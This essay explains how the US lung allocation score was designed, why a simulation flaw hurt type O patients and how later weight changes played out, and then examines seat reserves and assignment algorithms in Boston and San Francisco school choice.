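Until March 2023, the United States sorted patients waiting for a donated lung into classes, based partly on distance from the donor, and offered each lung to one class after another. It now ranks them all by one number, the lung composite allocation score. Simulations predicted that patients with type O blood would get more transplants under the new score, but they got fewer in its first three months.

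### How the score ranks candidates

When a lung becomes available, the matching system removes candidates who can't take it, for example because their blood type is incompatible, and calculates a score for everyone left. The organ procurement organization, the regional body that recovers and places organs, offers the lung to the candidate with the highest score, then to the next, until a hospital accepts. The score only ranks candidates. Researchers used an optimizer earlier to help choose the score's weights, but the matching system doesn't use one when it ranks candidates for a lung.

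Swanner (2023), in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type*, a proposal prepared for OPTN's lung committee, sets out the weights that took effect on 9 March 2023:

| Attribute | Most points available |
|---|---|
| Short expected survival over the next year without a transplant | 25 |
| Long expected survival over the five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Having donated an organ | 5 |
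| Blood type that few donors match | 5 |
| Antibodies against many donors | 5 |
| Height that few donors match | 5 |
| Short distance from the donor hospital | 10 |

Each attribute has a rating scale that turns a fact about the candidate into a number between 0 and 1. The score is Σ λ(m) × a(m), where a(m) is the candidate's rating on attribute m and λ(m) is that attribute's weight. A lung candidate's score depends only on her own data and the donor's, unlike Rosa's treatment at the clinic, which depended on who else turned up. The lung candidate can add up her points herself, although her rank depends on everyone else.

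The rating scales matter as much as the weights. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the formula for urgency, where d is the number of days a candidate can expect to live in the next year without a transplant:

points = 25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) ÷ 24

A candidate with no expected survival time gets 25 points for urgency, while one expected to live half a year gets about 4. Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025) report in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* that the median adult on the list in the score's first six months had an expected survival of 329 days, which is worth 0.4 points. For most candidates, then, the 25-point maximum in the table is a poor guide to how far urgency moves them up the list.

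### Choosing the weights

Only a simulation can estimate how these weights, like λ in the liver formula, affect deaths. Committees used to propose a policy, wait for the simulation, and revise. Developing the 2014 kidney allocation policy took about a decade and simulations of well over 30 options.

Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*, describe a faster tool, which they built for the lung committee:

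1. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights and ran each one 20 times through a simulator, which replayed the allocation of 3,326 lungs to 6,546 candidates from 2009 to 2011.
2. They fitted simple formulas that predict 47 outcomes directly from the weights, including deaths, transport distance and the gap in transplant rates between blood types.
3. An optimizer searched for the weights with the best predicted result on one outcome, subject to limits on others.
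4. They ran the chosen weights through the simulator again to check the prediction.

If f(j) is the formula for the outcome to be reduced and b(i) is the limit on outcome i, the third step is:

minimize f(j)(λ)

subject to f(i)(λ) ≤ b(i) for every other outcome i, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1.

The optimizer took seconds because it used the formulas instead of the slow simulator. The researchers changed the limit on distance step by step to produce a curve showing the tradeoff between deaths and distance. Committee members could then debate how many deaths would have to be prevented to justify a longer journey, which is easier than debating whether distance should count for 10 points or 15.

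The curve flattened at a distance weight of about 10%, so reducing the weight further would have lengthened journeys and prevented few additional deaths. For children, the researchers found that a weight of 15% to 20% was enough to keep transplant rates high, although an informal analysis had suggested 30%. The committee adopted 10% for distance and 20% for children. It had also made a value judgement that the curve could not settle, telling the researchers to give equal weight to survival with and without a transplant.

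Papalexopoulos and colleagues projected about 20% fewer deaths on the waiting list, or 118 fewer over two simulated years. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses national transplant data, ran separate simulations on patients from 2018 and 2019 and projected about 40% fewer deaths, or 175 fewer over two years.

The formulas closely reproduced the simulator's results, accounting for an average of 96% of the variation in an outcome and 98% of the variation in the gap between blood types. The simulator itself could still be wrong, and Papalexopoulos and colleagues warned that its errors would carry over to the formulas. They worried mainly that surgeons might accept different organs once the policy changed, but the error that caused the damage was much simpler.

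### The blood-type error

As with kidneys, candidates with type O blood can take lungs only from type O donors, who make up half of all donors. Candidates with type A can use 86% of donors, those with type B 62%, and those with type AB all of them. The old system generally offered a lung first to candidates with the same blood type as the donor. The new score dropped this rule so that a very sick type A patient could get a type O lung ahead of a healthier type O patient. Type O candidates got extra points to compensate.

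Type O candidates got only 0.455 of the 5 points for blood type. A candidate's rating was (100^x − 1) ÷ 99, where x is the share of donors that the candidate's blood type rules out. The committee had chosen this steep curve, which it also used for height and antibodies, to give the largest boost to people who can use hardly any donors. But no blood type rules out more than half of donors, and at x = 0.5 the rating is 9 ÷ 99, or about 9%. Anyone who read only the table of weights would have thought that blood type counted for ten times as much as it did.

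The committee had considered giving blood type more weight. What happened next shows how a wrong simulation can defeat a careful discussion:

1. In 2021, SRTR's simulations predicted that transplant rates for type O candidates would rise under every version of the score the committee was considering. The committee concluded that extra points would be unfair to everyone else.
2. The score took effect on 9 March 2023.
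3. In July, the committee received figures for the first three months. Transplants for type O patients had fallen from 308 to 276, while those for every other blood type had risen. The share of type O lungs that went to type O patients had dropped from 86.3% to 67.5%.
4. SRTR staff looked for the reason and found that their simulation had let patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. Many of the extra type O transplants it predicted could never have happened.
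5. On 27 September, OPTN raised type O's points from 0.455 to 5. Type B went from 0.24 to 2.24 and type A from 0.05 to 0.30.

The error was only in the simulation. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* confirms that the real matching system correctly screened out incompatible blood types.

More discussion of the tradeoff curves would not have exposed the problem. Papalexopoulos and colleagues had even required that the gap between blood types not grow, which was the right safeguard. They used an older version of the simulator than SRTR did, but the team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had to adjust for the same blood-type problem when it reused that version in 2023. So the requirement had probably been met only because simulated type O patients could take lungs that real ones could not have used.

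An analyst could have caught this before anyone saw a curve by counting the simulated transplants with incompatible blood types. The count should have been zero, apart from a few permitted cases in young children. Like adding up the hours in the clinic's schedule, this check is quick and doesn't require deciding how to weigh distance against deaths.

Instead, the problem showed up in the monitoring report, and only because the committee had decided in advance to track transplants by blood type. The totals would have satisfied an overseer who asked only whether the policy was saving lives. OPTN's *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* reports a 15.9% rise in lung transplants, while the number of people who left the list because they had died or become too sick fell from 52 to 30.

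### What the correction achieved

The committee's leaders compared 11 new rating scales. To predict each scale's effects, SRTR took recent lists of candidates for real donors, reordered them by that scale, and assumed that the candidate now at the original recipient's position would accept. It predicted that the chosen scale would raise the median distance between donor and recipient hospitals to 409 nautical miles. The actual median in the first three months was 417.

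The original tradeoff curve was much less accurate on distance. It predicted a median of about 175 nautical miles for a distance weight of 10%, but the actual median after March 2023 was 344. Some mismatch was likely because the curve was based on patients from more than a decade earlier. But the committee had picked 10% because the curve flattened there, and an error this large in distance means the flattening point may be wrong too.

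Transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6% in the first three months after the correction. Lyden and colleagues followed candidates for longer and adjusted for differences such as urgency and hospital. They found that type O candidates' transplant rate rose by 29%, with a wide margin of error (13% to 47%), but was still the lowest of any blood type. It rose from 40% to 52% of the rate that comparable type A candidates had before the correction.

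Lyden and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the corrected points had applied from the start. By late September 2023, about 58 more type O patients and about 48 fewer type A patients would have received a transplant. About five fewer type O patients and four more type A patients would have died, leaving the total at about 105 deaths. The error therefore changed who got a lung more than how many people died, so a count of deaths could not have revealed it.

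The new score has otherwise done much of what its designers hoped. OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* shows a lower death rate on the waiting list than before March 2023, with no change in survival six months after a transplant. But the gap for type O remained. By October 2025, candidates of every blood type were getting transplants faster than under the old system, but type O candidates had gained the least. The committee planned to use new simulations to give them higher priority, but OPTN's board first asked it to deal with a different problem.

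### Organs offered out of sequence

A procurement organization has to offer lungs in the order of the list. If it skips people and places the lungs with someone further down, it has allocated them out of sequence. Sometimes it has a good reason, as when a hospital turns down the lungs at the last minute and only a nearby patient can still use them, or when a donor's family is unable to wait any longer. The first candidate's hospital has an hour to reply and each later one has half an hour, so reaching the twentieth candidate can take about 11 hours.

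Halpern, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant* that out-of-sequence allocation rose from 4% of lung transplants before the new score to 10% afterwards, and that it tended to send medically complex lungs to less urgent patients. Rates ranged from 0% to 30% across procurement organizations.

Placing lungs out of sequence weakens any oversight of the score, because the published weights don't determine who gets those lungs. It also affects type O patients, who received 78% of the type O lungs placed out of sequence, compared with 87% of those placed in sequence, according to an analysis for the lung committee recorded in OPTN's (2025) minutes of 14 October. The simulator was trained on records that included both kinds of placement, so it could not show what would happen if everyone followed the list.

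On 21 February 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, sent the network a directive on the issue covering all organs. According to the network's reply (OPTN, 2025), the directive required it to improve its policies and definitions and draw up a plan to make its members comply.

HRSA argued that the new lung score was part of the cause. The first 25 candidates on a typical list came from about eight transplant hospitals before March 2023 and about 15 afterwards, so staff had more hospitals to deal with. HRSA also said that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score had changed allocation most, and much less in the West.

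The regional pattern is better evidence than the timing alone, but committee members had good reasons for doubt. A few procurement organizations accounted for most of the cases. Staff also tended to leave the list before they had worked through many hospitals, which makes it less likely that long lists wore them down. HRSA's representatives suggested that staff had learned to go straight to hospitals likely to accept. By autumn 2025 the practice was declining towards its earlier level, although nobody had changed the score.

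### The emergency change of weights

On 16 October 2025, OPTN's board asked the lung committee to consider giving distance more weight, so that fewer hospitals would appear near the top of each list. Early simulations suggested that this would shorten journeys but probably increase deaths on the waiting list and make access worse for type O patients. OPTN's (2025) minutes of 30 October record that the committee opposed any change expected to raise deaths. The board then asked for a proposal by 20 November.

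At the committee's meeting on 13 November, a member asked whether the researchers could model how much a new score would improve compliance. According to OPTN's minutes, an attendee replied that they couldn't, because human behaviour is too unpredictable. The committee therefore had estimates of how much each option would harm patients, but not of the improvement in compliance that the board wanted. It had to use the number of hospitals near the top of the list as a substitute.

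The results came back four days later. The option that did best combined a 15% weight on distance with a new rating scale that falls sharply between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles. It cut the median distance by about 100 nautical miles and left 14 hospitals in the first 25 places instead of 16, a small reduction compared with the increase since 2023. Deaths rose slightly, within the simulation's margin of error, and children and short candidates received slightly fewer transplants.

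Twelve committee members voted to leave the score unchanged and keep monitoring. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on a change. OPTN records that nine chose the 15% option and three abstained. On 20 November the board adopted the 15% option as an emergency action, by 30 votes to 2 according to OPTN. The other weights shrank in proportion, so urgency fell from 25 to 23.61 points and blood type from 5 to 4.72.

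The new rating scale for distance affects scores far more than the new weight does. Under the old formula, a candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.25 points fewer than one 400 miles away. Under the new formula, she gets 9 points fewer. This penalty grew sevenfold, although the weight on distance rose by only half. The board's resolution mentions the increase to 15% but not the new scale.

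Suppose a type O lung becomes available and two adults could use it. Nora has type O blood and is 1,000 miles away. Karl has type A blood and is 400 miles away. They are alike in every other respect. Their points for blood type and distance under the three versions of the score are:

| Score in force from | Nora | Karl | First offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 7.6 | 8.5 | Karl |
| September 2023 | 12.2 | 8.7 | Nora |
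| May 2026 | 8.5 | 13.0 | Karl |

The 2023 correction moved Nora to first place, and the emergency change moved her back to second. Beyond the first 400 miles, her blood type now makes up for only about 300 miles of extra distance.

A more urgent candidate can still rank above a closer one, but she now has to be much sicker. Suppose two candidates have the same blood type, and one is 400 miles from the donor and can expect to live the whole year, while the other is 1,000 miles away and sicker. Under the old formula, the distant candidate came first if her expected survival was below about 275 days. Now she comes first only if it is below about 102 days. Some penalty for distance is reasonable, since long journeys are expensive and can harm the lungs. But a committee that had to defend a change from 275 days to 102 would have had a different discussion from one raising a weight from 10% to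 15%.

### Objections from patient groups

In a letter of 24 February 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), supported by 17 other patient groups, asked HRSA and OPTN to explain the decision. The foundation objected that the board had overridden its own experts without consulting patients, that out-of-sequence allocation had largely resolved itself, and that the change would increase deaths among the hardest-to-match patients. The foundation reports that the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation later criticized the lack of evidence and the use of the emergency procedure.

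The claim about deaths is stronger than the evidence, because the increase in the simulation was small enough to be chance. The claim that the board overrode the committee is fair, although the board chose the version the committee considered least harmful.

The objection to the emergency procedure is harder to answer. The new weights took effect on 7 May 2026, five and a half months after the vote. OPTN normally allows at least 45 days for public comment, less than a third of that time. In 2023, it corrected the type O points within 11 weeks of the first monitoring report, including two weeks of public comment before the board voted. This time, patients could comment only after the board had decided. HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026) shows that the comment period ran until 3 July, when the new score was already being used to decide who received offers.

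SRTR also expected to finish a new simulator around March 2026, according to OPTN's (2025) minutes of an August meeting. If it was ready on time, the board could have used it to test the change before the change took effect.

### What monitoring can detect this time

OPTN plans to give the committee monthly figures and a detailed report every three months, broken down by blood type, height, age, distance and other characteristics. It does not appear to have published any results yet. The new weights expire after 12 months unless the board adopts them permanently.

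The plan treats August 2025 to early May 2026 as a separate period, when attention to out-of-sequence allocation had increased but the score had not changed. This is a sensible precaution, because otherwise the new weights could be credited with a decline that began before the score changed.

The change's effect on deaths will be hard to measure. HRSA's representative told the committee that data on the change would be available in about two months. When a member asked whether OPTN could reverse the change if it had harmed a group of patients by then, an attendee replied that OPTN could withdraw the policy or adjust another part of it. But only 52 people left the list because of death or severe illness in the three months before March 2023, and only 30 in the three months after. If the new weights raised deaths by a tenth, that would mean a handful of people each quarter, too few to distinguish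 from chance. An SRTR representative warned the committee of this, and added that patients who wait longer may survive to transplant in much worse condition, which a count of deaths would not show.

The blood-type error was easier to detect because it affected a large group and a frequent event. The best early warning now comes from the same measures, which are how often type O and short candidates receive transplants and how sick they are when they do. Even these may not be enough to judge whether the change was worthwhile, because the board would still have to decide how many late or lost transplants to accept in exchange for a more orderly list.

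### The kidney version

OPTN intended to use the same kind of score for every organ. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update* lists similar attributes for kidneys from deceased donors: urgency, expected outcome, biology, access and efficiency. These kidneys are separate from the exchanges between living donors. The update is a progress report, and OPTN has not adopted a policy based on it.

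HRSA has since paused the work. Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, attributes the pause mainly to a shortage of money and staff time while OPTN deals with more urgent problems. Before the work can resume, OPTN must submit a plan to deal with out-of-sequence allocation of lungs, and another to monitor and limit it in the next organ to get a score. Lynch gives the heart as an example of that organ, so kidney patients may have to wait longer still.

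## Seat reserves and assignment rules in school choice

A reserve sets aside a number of places for members of a named group. Boston's public schools gave children who lived nearby priority for half the seats at each school. Like the lung score's original points for blood type, this rule did much less than it seemed to, changing hardly anyone's assignment.

### Boston's walk zones

Until 1999, Boston took race into account when it assigned pupils, and children in a school's "walk zone" had priority for all of its seats. When the district stopped using race, many residents wanted a return to neighbourhood schools. The school committee worried that nearby pupils could then take every seat at some schools, so it limited the walk-zone priority to half of each school's seats. The superintendent hoped this would satisfy both supporters of neighbourhood schools and families who wanted more choice.

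In *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston*, Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2013) checked whether the compromise worked. They took the school rankings that families submitted from 2009 to 2012 and reran the match with no walk-zone priority, then with priority at every seat. They could reuse the rankings because Boston used deferred acceptance and let families rank as many schools as they liked, so ranking honestly was the best strategy whatever the priorities were.

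The assignments were closer to what they would have been with no walk-zone priority than with priority at every seat, though a real compromise should have produced results somewhere near the middle. In K1, the entry grade for four-year-olds, removing the priority would have changed only 3% of applicants' assignments, while extending it to every seat would have changed 19%. In sixth grade, the figures were 1% and 10%.

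The cause was the processing order, which put the reserved seats before the open ones. Sönmez, who worked on the study, explains that the district's software treated each school as two half-size schools, one with walk-zone priority and one without. The programmers had to decide which half each pupil would apply to first, and they chose the half with the priority. The choice probably looked like a harmless technicality. Sönmez traces the error to 2005, when the district adopted deferred acceptance, and says it is unclear whether the previous procedure had the same flaw.

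### Why the order matters

Suppose a school has ten seats and reserves five for nearby pupils. Ten nearby pupils and ten pupils from elsewhere apply. A lottery numbers them from 1 to 20, with 1 being the best, and the nearby pupils happen to draw all the odd numbers.

| Rule | Who gets the reserved seats | Who gets the open seats | Nearby pupils admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | – | 1 to 10 | 5 |
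| Reserved seats filled first | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 5 |
| Open seats filled first | 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 8 |

If the school fills the reserved seats first, it admits the same ten pupils as it would with no reserve. The reserved seats go to nearby pupils who would have got in anyway. The best lottery number among the remaining nearby pupils is 11, so none of them gets an open seat.

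If the school fills the open seats first, pupils 1, 3 and 5 take open seats and leave the reserved ones for other nearby pupils with worse numbers. Pupils 11, 13 and 15 then get in instead of pupils 6, 8 and 10, who live further away. To admit eight nearby pupils while filling reserved seats first, the school would have to reserve eight seats instead of five.

Economists call the first kind of reserve a "minimum guarantee" and the second kind "over and above". A minimum guarantee suits a district that only wants at least half of a school's pupils to live nearby. Dur and colleagues argue that Boston wanted the second kind, with everyone competing equally for the open half. The 1999 policy document is less clear than they suggest. It describes the other half as "open to students outside of the walk zone", which could also mean that half the pupils come from further away. But the public thought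 the policy gave nearby pupils an advantage, when it gave them almost none.

Dur and colleagues calculated how many K1 applicants would get a school in their walk zone under different rules:

| Rule | Applicants assigned to a walk-zone school |
|---|---|
| No walk-zone priority | 46.2% |
| Half the seats reserved, filled first | 46.6% |
| Boston's actual procedure | 47.2% |
| Half reserved: half of these filled first, then the open seats, then the rest | 50.7% |
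| Half reserved, filled last | 54.8% |
| Walk-zone priority at every seat | 57.4% |

About a quarter of applicants got no school in this round, which is why even the last figure is not higher. Boston's actual procedure differed slightly from filling all the reserved seats first, because siblings from outside the walk zone tried for open seats first.

If Boston had filled the open seats before the reserved ones, 8.2% more of the grade's applicants would have been assigned to walk-zone schools. That is almost three-quarters of the difference between giving walk-zone priority at no seats and giving it at every seat. Boston's 50% reserve had about the same effect as a 5% to 10% reserve would have had with the open seats filled first.

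The order mainly determined which children got their first choice and hardly affected how many did, so a district that monitored only the share of satisfied families would not have noticed the problem.

The researchers also tested a more complicated remedy, in which the school alternates between reserved and open seats and uses a separate lottery for each kind. This put 51.7% of applicants in walk-zone schools, almost exactly midway between the two extremes. But the share of children left without a school was 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points higher than under the rules with one lottery, and officials would have had to explain why each child had two lottery numbers. A district could get a similar balance with one lottery by filling the open seats first and choosing a smaller reserve.

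### How Boston dropped the priority

In January 2012, Mayor Thomas Menino promised a new system that would send children to schools closer to home. An advisory committee spent a year studying the question, and the district held more than 70 public meetings. People noticed that nearby pupils got about half the seats at popular schools but almost none of the open seats. Some supporters of neighbourhood schools suspected that the priority for nearby pupils wasn't working but could not explain why.

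Parag Pathak and Sönmez presented the explanation to the committee in January 2013. By then, many members supported a new plan that would give each family a shorter list of schools based on its address. Combining that plan with filling the open seats first might have favoured nearby pupils too much, so district officials proposed the middle option in the table. It fills half of the reserved seats before the open ones and half after.

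Others opposed any change that would help nearby pupils. The Metropolitan Area Planning Council, a regional planning agency, argued that such a change would hurt Black and Hispanic pupils, who depended more on good schools outside their walk zones. The advisory committee recommended keeping the existing order pending further study. Sönmez, who was a party to the dispute and so not a neutral witness, suspects that some members liked a 50% reserve that looked like a concession without requiring them to give anything up.

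He and Pathak then told the school committee that the district had misled families by accident and would be doing so deliberately if it kept the rule. Superintendent Carol Johnson agreed that the system had to be honest. In March 2013, on her recommendation, the committee abolished the walk-zone priority for elementary and middle schools and adopted the address-based lists.

Disclosure therefore corrected a false impression but did not give neighbourhood advocates the advantage they thought they already had. This outcome was legitimate because the researchers could show what each rule did but had no special authority to say how many seats nearby children deserved.

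### An experiment on reserves

Boston's processing order was hidden in software, but publishing it might not have been enough. In *Reversing Reserves*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2020) tested whether people understand the order when they can see it. They recruited 1,013 members of a national survey panel that roughly represents the American population.

Each participant imagined being one of 200 applicants, half "Blue" and half "Green", for 100 school seats or work visas. The participant always belonged to the group with the reserve. Participants read how each policy would fill the places, stage by stage, then answered four questions to check their understanding and saw the correct answers. They then chose between two policies six times. The researchers simulated one of these choices and paid the participant $5 if it gave them a place.

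For example, a participant might have to choose between reserving the last 40 seats and reserving the first 65. With the last 40 reserved, the two groups split the first 60 seats about equally, so the favoured group can expect 30 + 40 = 70 seats. With the first 65 reserved, it can expect only those 65. The smaller reserve is better for the participant, and a policy that fills its reserve first would need more than 70 reserved seats to beat it.

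The researchers varied the number of reserved seats to see when people switched policies. Someone who counts reserved seats but ignores the order in which they are filled will switch to the reserve filled first once it has more than 40 seats. The share of choices in its favour rose by 40 percentage points at that threshold. Someone who chooses correctly will switch only above 70 seats, where the share rose by 3 points. The researchers therefore estimate that people ignored the order in 40% of choices and followed the best rule in 3%. Between the two thresholds, people chose the worse policy 65% to 79% of the time.

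The other choices matched neither rule exactly. Some people may have realized that the order mattered but underestimated its effect, though the researchers calculate that this accounts for at most about 20%.

Participants who were more educated, and those who did better on cognitive tests and on the comprehension questions, were more likely to count seats and ignore the order. Pathak and colleagues suggest that these people understood nearly all of the procedure but missed one subtle point. If so, explaining the procedure more clearly could lead more people to make this mistake, because they would move from guessing to counting seats.

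The participants had little at stake and spent about eight minutes on the study, while campaigners and officials have more time and better reasons to think carefully. But small payments probably don't fully explain the result, because Boston's campaigners argued about walk zones for a year without finding the answer themselves.

### Publishing what a reserve does

The experiment suggests that publishing a rule is not enough for oversight, even if the rule is complete, accurate and plainly written. In the ten-seat example, one reserved seat filled last would admit six nearby pupils, while five reserved seats filled first would admit only five. A dishonest official could offer the five seats and be thanked for them, even though they would change nothing.

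A district can protect against this by also running the match without the reserve and publishing how many students' assignments change. A parent who would not spot the flaw in the processing order can see that a priority covering half the seats changed 3% of assignments. The count is most reliable under procedures where families do best by ranking schools honestly, because under other procedures they might have submitted different lists without the reserve.

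The United States has had the same problem with H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers. A 2004 law provides for 85,000 visas a year and reserves 20,000 of them for people with advanced degrees, but it doesn't specify the order in which to allocate reserved and unreserved visas. In *Immigration Lottery Design*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2025) found that the choice among procedures consistent with the law's main requirements could change the number of visas going to people with advanced degrees by as much as 14,000 in an average year, or 70% of the reserve.

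Officials changed the immigration lottery procedure several times for administrative convenience, usually without public debate. In 2019, following an executive order, the government adopted the allocation order most favourable to people with advanced degrees. According to *Immigration Lottery Design*, two earlier changes had larger effects, so the amount of attention a change received did not reliably reflect its size.

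### Top trading cycles

A reserve is only one part of an assignment rule. A district also has to choose the procedure that turns priorities and families' lists into assignments, and the one that serves pupils' wishes best may be hard to explain. The main alternative to deferred acceptance is top trading cycles, which lets pupils trade their priorities. In the three-pupil example from the first section, Ana wants South most, and Ben and Cleo both want North. Ana has the highest priority at North, and Ben has the highest at South and East. The procedure works like this:

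1. Draw an arrow from each pupil to her favourite school, and from each school to the pupil with the highest priority there.
2. Look for a cycle. The arrows run from Ana to South, from South to Ben, from Ben to North, and from North back to Ana.
3. Give each pupil in the cycle the school her arrow leads to. Ana gets South and Ben gets North.
4. Remove these pupils and the seats they took, then repeat with whoever is left. Cleo gets East.

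Under top trading cycles, Ana and Ben both get their first choices, whereas deferred acceptance gave them their second. Cleo gets East under both procedures. Any change to a top trading cycles assignment that helps one pupil hurts another, and honest ranking is still the best strategy.

The drawback is that Cleo now has justified envy of Ben, who got into North by trading his priority at South. Under deferred acceptance, the district could tell her that North had admitted only pupils with higher priority than hers, but now it has to tell her about a trade between two other children.

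Whether Cleo has a fair complaint depends on what the priorities are for. If they only decide who goes first when too many children want a school, she loses nothing from the trade, since she would have gone to East anyway. But if she has priority at North because her brother goes there, the district may think it owes her that seat before it lets Ben in.

Boston considered top trading cycles before it adopted deferred acceptance in 2005, but its superintendent thought that trades behind the scenes would make assignments less transparent. New Orleans used top trading cycles in 2012, when it introduced a single application for charter and traditional public schools, and replaced it with deferred acceptance a year later. The reasons given included the difficulty of explaining trades and the problem of pupils losing seats to others with lower priority. Pathak has argued that few districts use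 top trading cycles more because it is hard to explain and because of the examples of Boston and New York than because of justified envy.

Later work made the results easier to explain. Leshno and Lo (2021), in *The Cutoff Structure of Top Trading Cycles in School Choice*, showed that one cutoff for each pair of schools can describe the final assignment. A pupil can get into North if her priority is high enough at North or at another school whose priority she could trade for a seat at North. Without following the arrows, Cleo could see that she was second at North and last at the other two schools, and that she would have needed to be first at one of them.

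This is still harder to use than deferred acceptance's single cutoff per school. A district with 72 elementary programmes, as San Francisco had, would need up to 5,184 cutoffs (72 × 72) instead of 72. A website could do the comparison for each family, but the family would have to trust the website or find someone to check it.

### San Francisco's "lottery"

San Francisco adopted a version of top trading cycles in 2011. Families could rank as many of the city's elementary schools as they liked. Siblings of current pupils had the highest priority, followed by children from the areas with the lowest test scores. The district wanted to reduce racial isolation, give pupils fair access to good schools and make the process transparent.

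In December 2018, the school board voted to replace the system. Segregation had increased since 2011, and many families were unhappy with a process they found opaque and unpredictable.

To find the reasons, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) interviewed 13 parents, read online discussions and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017 for *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*. None of these 13 parents felt they clearly understood how the algorithm worked. Many parents called it "the lottery" and thought it was mostly or entirely random, though it used random numbers only to break ties. Some people had told one parent to list as many schools as possible, while others had told her to list only two.

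Ranking schools honestly was the best strategy in theory, but applying was still hard. Parents first had to find out which schools they liked, and one compared visiting them to a full-time job. Another parent, who had a child with special needs and no car, heard about a suitable school three blocks uphill. The formula treated that school as available to her, but she could not realistically get her child there in the rain.

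The applications also show how a good score on the algorithm's own measure can hide a problem:

| | Children with priority for living in a low-scoring area | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| Got their first choice | 96% | 58% |
| Average number of schools listed | 5.5 | 11.6 |
| Third graders meeting the English standard at the school they joined | 45.0% | 57.2% |

Children with priority got their first choices at a very high rate, but they still went to schools with lower test scores. The priority helped some of them, because their neighbourhood schools averaged only 31.6%. But an algorithm that follows families' lists can't correct for lists that reflect long journeys, missing information or fear of racism at a school. Families' choices also differed by race and income, so satisfying them reproduced much of the city's segregation.

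Robertson and colleagues suggest that the longer lists may show that better-off families were trying to game the system. This is weak evidence, because listing more schools isn't dishonest, and a family without priority has good reason to add alternatives. The interviews are also a poor guide to the families the district most wanted to help. The researchers recruited parents through online groups, and they acknowledge that low-income, Black and Hispanic families were underrepresented.

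The study also does not show that top trading cycles was the cause. Deferred acceptance would have used the same lists and distances and a similar lottery. Switching to it might have made individual rejections easier to explain, but it would not have guaranteed any family a school near home.

*Algorithmic School Assignment, Neoliberalism, and the Meaning of Fairness*, presented in August 2026, adds surveys and further interviews with San Francisco parents. It reports that parents disagreed about both what fairness means and how fair the system was, and that their views varied with race, class and where they lived. Being able to rank schools helped parents accept the results. This is a warning for overseers, since parents may feel a process is fair even when it gives their children worse schools.

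### The replacement in 2026

The Frisc attributes the zone-based policy's repeated delays first to the pandemic and then to a school-closure plan that the district later shelved. The neighbourhood system that the board now prefers still needs its final vote in April 2027. According to SFUSD (2026), it will start with children who enrol in 2028–29, and the guarantee will hold whenever a family applies.

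The district says families found the old process complicated and that a child's school "should not come down to luck". Boehm (2026) reports in *SFUSD board backs neighborhood schools, ending elementary school lottery* that families could still apply to certain schools with special programmes, such as language immersion.

*S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* (Boehm, 2026) reports that many parents expect to dislike the new system even more than the lottery. *SFUSD to Replace School Lottery With Neighborhood-Based Enrollment System* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that before the vote, families urged the district to slow down because its options did not address inequities in underserved neighbourhoods. The district has promised to invest in schools everywhere, starting with the most underserved areas, but families have to choose a school before they can know whether the district will keep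 that promise.

### What simplicity can cost

A guaranteed neighbourhood school is far easier to understand than either matching procedure. A parent can look up her address and see which school her child is guaranteed, without learning about trades, cutoffs or lottery numbers. She can also check the assignment herself more easily than any proof log or audit would let her check a matching algorithm's result.

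The disadvantage falls on families who want a school other than their local one. Robertson and colleagues cite a district analysis of 2013–14 in which 54% of kindergarten applicants did not list their local school. In 2017, about three-quarters of the children with priority for living in a low-scoring area enrolled at a school outside those areas. If the new system had sent all these children to their local schools, many would have gone to schools with much lower test scores. This comparison overstates the likely loss, because citywide programmes will remain, the new boundaries don't exist yet, and test scores partly reflect pupils' backgrounds. But it shows how a rule that everyone understands can still leave some families worse off.

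The long study of San Francisco's options that Roth summarizes found that zones with reserves would make high-poverty schools less segregated and keep children fairly close to home, but would give families less choice. Citywide choice with reserves and a priority based on distance could reduce segregation further, but families would find it harder to predict their school. Either option would need a processing order, and the board would have to avoid repeating Boston's mistake.

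The case for simplicity is weaker when the choice is only between deferred acceptance and top trading cycles, because families list schools in order of preference under both. Deferred acceptance is simpler only in that its rejections are easier to explain. In the three-pupil example, it denies Ana and Ben their first choices without getting Cleo a better school. In a real district, the loss might be too small to matter or large enough to justify a harder explanation. Officials can find out by running both procedures on the same lists and counting who gains, who loses and how many pupils have justified envy.

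San Francisco could make a similar comparison before the vote in April by drawing draft boundaries, applying them to last year's kindergarten applicants, and publishing how many children from each neighbourhood would lose a school they had ranked above their local one. The count wouldn't be exact, since some parents listed schools strategically and others would move house or apply to citywide programmes. But families could see roughly what they would give up for a guaranteed seat before it is too late for the board to change the plan.
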